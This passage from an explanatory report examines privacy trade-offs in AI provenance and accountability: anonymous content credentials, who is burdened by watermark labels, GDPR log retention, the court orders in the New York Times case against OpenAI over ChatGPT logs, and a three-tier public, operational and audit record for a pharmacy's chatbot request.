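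|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate the signer makes, under a pseudonym | Yes | No outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for each file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Signatures designed to be unlinkable | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a valid certificate | No | No | Partly |

Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new certificate for each picture. This stops the public from linking two pictures through their certificates, but the issuer can still recognise each certificate, and a court could order the issuer to help identify the owner. Unlinkable signatures would let a photographer prove membership of a news agency without revealing which member took the picture, even to the agency. Paquin has built prototypes of the last two methods. Current checking software would need changes to read the anonymised credentials.

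The privacy risk also depends on the type of content. *Provenance Without Surveillance*, a talk by Meta engineers (Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi, 2026), distinguishes fully synthetic content from AI edits to a user's own photograph. The edited photograph may carry its camera data, which a fully synthetic image doesn't have.

For text, Anthropic says its watermark carries no user data, so the mark alone would not have exposed the nurse.

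### Who an "AI was used" label burdens

Anonymity doesn't help people whose work loses credibility because of the mark itself. Masnick argues that a watermark reduces every use of AI to whether someone used it at all, and gives people who oppose any use a way to accuse others. Masnick is particularly concerned about non-native English speakers and some disabled people. A translator who corrects Claude's draft, or a writer who can't type and has Claude tidy up dictated text, could get the same mark as someone who had Claude write an entire essay.

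Meyer's *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers* describes a 2023 test in which Stanford researchers ran seven commercial AI detectors on human-written essays. The detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, probably because the writers' word choices were more predictable. A watermark detector looks for a secret pattern, so predictable word choices shouldn't confuse it in the same way. But it could correctly flag an essay that a student wrote in Portuguese and had Claude translate, and a teacher could then wrongly conclude that the student had cheated.

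*Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) argues that even perfect detection might reveal little about a person's intellectual contribution. For example, a paper would carry the watermark if a researcher spent years on the experiment and had Claude rewrite the text, but not if the researcher took the idea from Claude and wrote it up by hand.

The experiments in which AI labels lowered readers' trust make these worries plausible. A more specific label, such as "AI translated this text", would be fairer to the translator. But a label such as "AI cleaned up dictation" might reveal a disability, so the writer should be able to leave that detail out.

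### Keeping logs or deleting them

Investigators want companies to keep logs because complaints can arrive late, but users may want companies to delete their conversations so that nobody can steal or subpoena them.

Under its principle of data minimisation, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. They must also stop storing it in identifiable form once that purpose no longer requires it. Health data gets extra protection. People can ask a company to erase their data, although there are exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. A request number is personal data for the pharmacy if it can link the number to a customer's account.

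Under the GDPR, the pharmacy could justify keeping the time, model snapshot and retrieved leaflet to investigate wrong doses, but it would find it much harder to justify keeping every conversation for ten years in case one became useful.

One possible schedule would keep the text for 90 days and the metadata for two years, but keep the text of any disputed request until the dispute ends. If a customer first complained after four months, the metadata would still be available but the transcript would not. In the pharmacy's case, the new snapshot would have looked like the obvious cause, and the engineer would have had no evidence about the wrong leaflet.

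Storing a hash instead of the text doesn't fully resolve the conflict. If an answer were just "four times a day", someone with the log could hash a few likely answers and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and keeping that number in a separate, secure place.

Some businesses sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider normally doesn't store their questions and answers after responding. Schmalbach notes that OpenRouter lets customers limit their requests to services with such a policy. Under such a contract, someone who later stole the provider's logs should not find the pharmacy's conversations in them. But the pharmacy would hold the only transcript, so an auditor would have no provider copy to check it against. The contract could still let the provider keep the snapshot and filter status without the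 text.

### The New York Times's case against OpenAI

A court can override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat outputs that it would otherwise have deleted.

OpenAI failed in June 2025 to overturn the order requiring it to preserve users' chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Many other people have good reasons to delete a chat, such as keeping health information private. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, according to TechRound.

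By then OpenAI and the newspapers were also fighting over existing chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that in November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. They were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The order didn't affect business or API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so questions to a pharmacy's assistant through the API would not have been included.

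OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the newspapers instead of producing the whole sample. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld her rulings on 5 January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Law360 reports that Wang relied on existing court orders and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" of the chats. These measures offer some protection, but removing names may not hide the identity of someone who described a rare illness, an unusual job and a small village in the same chat.

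In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs predate OpenAI's filter for blocking copied passages from books and news articles. The date of a filter change therefore helped define which logs the court ordered OpenAI to produce.

In July, the newspapers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting chat logs and hiding tools that could search for the newspapers' content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI rejected the accusations and said it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which can decide issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes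 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The count comes from one side of the case, and a broader definition of copying could give a higher number. Still, a court may order the disclosure of millions of private conversations to find a few relevant passages. A search by OpenAI would have exposed far fewer chats, but the newspapers would have had to trust their opponent to find the right ones. An independent auditor could have run the search instead.

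### What providers want to keep secret

Providers also have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Schmalbach's list of what they may withhold includes safety systems, infrastructure details, security-sensitive logic and proprietary ways of optimising a service. A competitor could copy detailed routing rules, and an attacker could use a map of the servers to choose a target. The route receipt therefore uses general descriptions, such as "capacity fallback", without naming the provider that failed.

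Ordinary numbers can also leak information. The pharmacy's 1,840 input tokens show that its app adds a lot of hidden material to a short question. Response times and token counts may give a competitor clues about a model's size or a provider's spare capacity. The size and timing of traffic can give an observer clues about the subject of an encrypted conversation. Rounding the numbers reduces these leaks but makes it harder for the customer to check a bill.

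A provider could also use trade secrecy to hide an embarrassing fact. If the provider alone decides what to withhold, nobody else can tell whether it has a good reason. During Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, even an arbitrary label for each group of servers could have helped customers find the pattern.

### Three views of the pharmacy's record

The main compromise is Schmalbach's three views: public, operational (for companies that run a service) and audit. The table applies them to the pharmacy's request.

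| Field | Public | Pharmacy | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A separate random number | req-7f3a91 | req-7f3a91 |
| Time | 1 December 2026 | 14:03:27 that day | 14:03:27 that day |
| Model | examplechat-2026-11-20 | The same snapshot | Snapshot and hash of its weights |
| Compute | Low effort | Effort and token counts | Effort, token counts and processing records |
| Safety filters | No action | Status of each filter | Status, scores and thresholds |
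| Server | Withheld: security | Group 7 | Machine and software version |
| Question, answer and leaflet | Withheld: health data | In the pharmacy's own log | Available for a specific complaint |
| Customer account | Withheld: privacy | In a separate database | Withheld unless the case requires it |

The customer could quote the random number in a complaint, and the pharmacy could use it to find the request. If the pharmacy deleted the link between the two numbers after the complaint period, the random number would no longer lead to an account. The nurse would be safer under this system, but the pharmacy could still identify her until it deleted the link.

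The provider marks each withheld field with a reason, as in a route receipt, so a reader can ask the auditor to check the reason. Providers need to apply these marks consistently. If a provider withheld the filter category only when a conversation mentioned self-harm, the word "withheld" would reveal the subject.

Courts already use a similar arrangement. PayAuthors notes that OpenAI's October brief has a redacted public version and a full version under seal. A judge can read the hidden parts and decide whether they should stay secret. An auditor would need similar independence from the provider.

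### What the views cost and who could abuse them

Storage would cost the pharmacy little. At 200 questions an hour for 12 hours a day, it would create about 876,000 records a year, which would take up less than a gigabyte if each were a kilobyte.

Staff time would cost more. Schmalbach acknowledges that receipts require access controls, retention policies, interface design and support. If the pharmacy received ten complaints a month and an employee spent an hour finding and redacting the record for each, the work would take 120 hours a year. A small pharmacy would probably rely on its software supplier for much of this work, giving another company access to the records.

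A curious employee could look up a neighbour's questions, so the pharmacy would need to record each search of its log and have someone review those searches. The auditor would be an even more attractive target for hackers if it collected records from many providers. It could reduce this risk by inspecting records on the provider's systems instead of taking copies. A provider could also mark too many fields as withheld, which the auditor could expose by publishing how often each company withholds them.

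These controls offer less protection against a government that can legally demand the records. Paquin describes a news agency that doesn't want to be able to identify its own photographers, so that nobody can force it to name them. The pharmacy could similarly let people use its assistant without an account. But if it later discovered that the assistant had told someone the wrong dose, it couldn't warn them.
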